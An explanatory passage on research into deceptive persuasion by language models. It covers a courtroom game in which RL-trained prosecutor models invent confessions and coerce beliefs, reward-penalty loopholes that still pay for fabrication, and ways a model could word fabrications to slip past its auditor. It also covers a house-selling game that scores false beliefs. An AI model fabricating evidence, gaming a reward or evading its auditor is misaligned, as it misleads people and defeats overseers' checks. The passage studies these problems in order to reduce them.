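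The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones. A prosecutor can drop the phrase "over 90%" without weakening its case, but if it drops an invented confession, it loses what looks like evidence.

The most surprising result was that models trained to detect fabrications became almost perfect at it, yet used about as many misaligned strategies as before. During reinforcement learning, they classified true and false statements, including real evidence with one detail changed, so that length and style would not reveal the answer. The penalty reduced misbehaviour without making the models much better at detection. Being able to recognise fabrications evidently does little to stop models from producing them if the reward still favours doing so.

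### What a penalty of 0.3 allows

The penalised reward was

reward = *b*₃ − *b*₀ + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × *m*,

where *m* is the number of different misaligned strategies in the game. What follows is an inference from this formula, which Wei and colleagues did not test, and the beliefs in the table are invented. The juror starts at 0.1, and the table ignores the format score.

| Prosecutor's conduct | Final belief | Shift | Penalty | Reward |
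|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real evidence only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One fabrication that helps a little | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| One fabrication that helps a lot | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Six fabrications | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| One fabrication and belief coercion | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.28 |

The reward for a fabrication still exceeds the penalty if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief. Belief cannot exceed 1, so this is impossible when the juror would reach 0.7 or higher on the real evidence alone. The incentive to fabricate remains in weaker cases, where a fabrication is most likely to lead to a conviction that the real evidence would not have produced.

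Each type of misconduct counts only once, so a second fabrication adds no further penalty. A prosecutor that has already invented a confession gains by adding an invented video, even if the video moves the juror's belief by only 0.01. Multiplying the penalty by the number of fabricated claims would remove this loophole.

The training method compares attempts at the same case with each other. If every attempt contains a fabrication and no other misconduct, each loses 0.3, and the differences between their scores are the same as they would be without a penalty. The penalty can therefore teach the model to stop fabricating only if some attempts contain no fabrication. Good demonstrations may have helped partly because they make an honest attempt more likely.

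A penalty is subtracted from the reward for persuasion, so a large enough gain in persuasion can outweigh it. A minimum requirement, such as giving no reward to any game with a fabrication, would prevent that. So would a penalty of 1 or more for each type of misconduct, because no shift in belief could outweigh it. But stricter rules make the auditor's mistakes more serious. If the auditor catches only three in four fabrications, a penalty of 0.3 averages 0.225 per fabrication, and a false alarm punishes an honest argument.

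To test the auditor, language-processing researchers reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. This is encouraging, but the reviewers started from the auditor's verdicts, which may have influenced them. None of the 30 games came from the models trained on belief change alone, which fabricated the most. The same auditor also set the penalties and measured the improvement, so a model that had learned to word its fabrications in ways the auditor missed would have appeared to behave better.

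### Penalising false beliefs

Another approach scores what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, created the house and nutrition games that Wei and colleagues borrowed. Their seller knows whether a house has features such as a garage or a garden, and tries to persuade a buyer to come and see it. If *D* is the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth across all the features, and the seller speaks *n* times, then

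false-belief score = (*D* after − *D* before) / *n*.

Suppose the house has no garage, so the truth is 0, and the seller's vague remarks about parking move the buyer's belief in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9. This adds 0.4 to the distance, even if none of the remarks were false. Across 60 conversations, this score had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, higher than that of counts of false or deceptive statements.

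The researchers then trained a small Llama model to keep the score low in the house game. In the table, higher task scores mean more success with the buyer, and the false-belief scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task score | False-belief score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B with ordinary chat training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B after imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
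| Llama 8B after reinforcement learning against false beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning cut the false-belief score by 77.6% compared with ordinary chat training. The researchers report no significant loss in performance, but the task score fell by about a quarter. Imitating filtered conversations halved the false-belief score with almost no loss in task performance. Clean demonstrations worked better here than in the courtroom game, perhaps because no outcome reward was applied afterwards to undo their effect.

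Telling a model to be truthful did not guarantee that it would be in the courtroom game, although a similar instruction sharply reduced GPT-4o's false claims about conspiracy theories. Even in the conspiracy conversations, accurate claims could mislead. Costello and colleagues found that the model still raised belief in the theories by 5.1 points in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims.

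*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training, whether a reward will lead a model to make claims it cannot support. It also offers a training schedule that avoids this. The experiments used small models on coding, school mathematics and an artificial task, so they do not show whether the check would work for persuasive writing.

Scoring false beliefs requires knowing the truth, so it can't be applied to the question of a defendant's guilt. For a rewriting system, though, the source text can supply the relevant facts. A developer could ask a simulated reader of the lamp advertisement whether the trial found any side effects. If the advertisement left out the headaches, the reader would probably answer no, and that answer would be scored as a false belief even though every claim in the advertisement was true.
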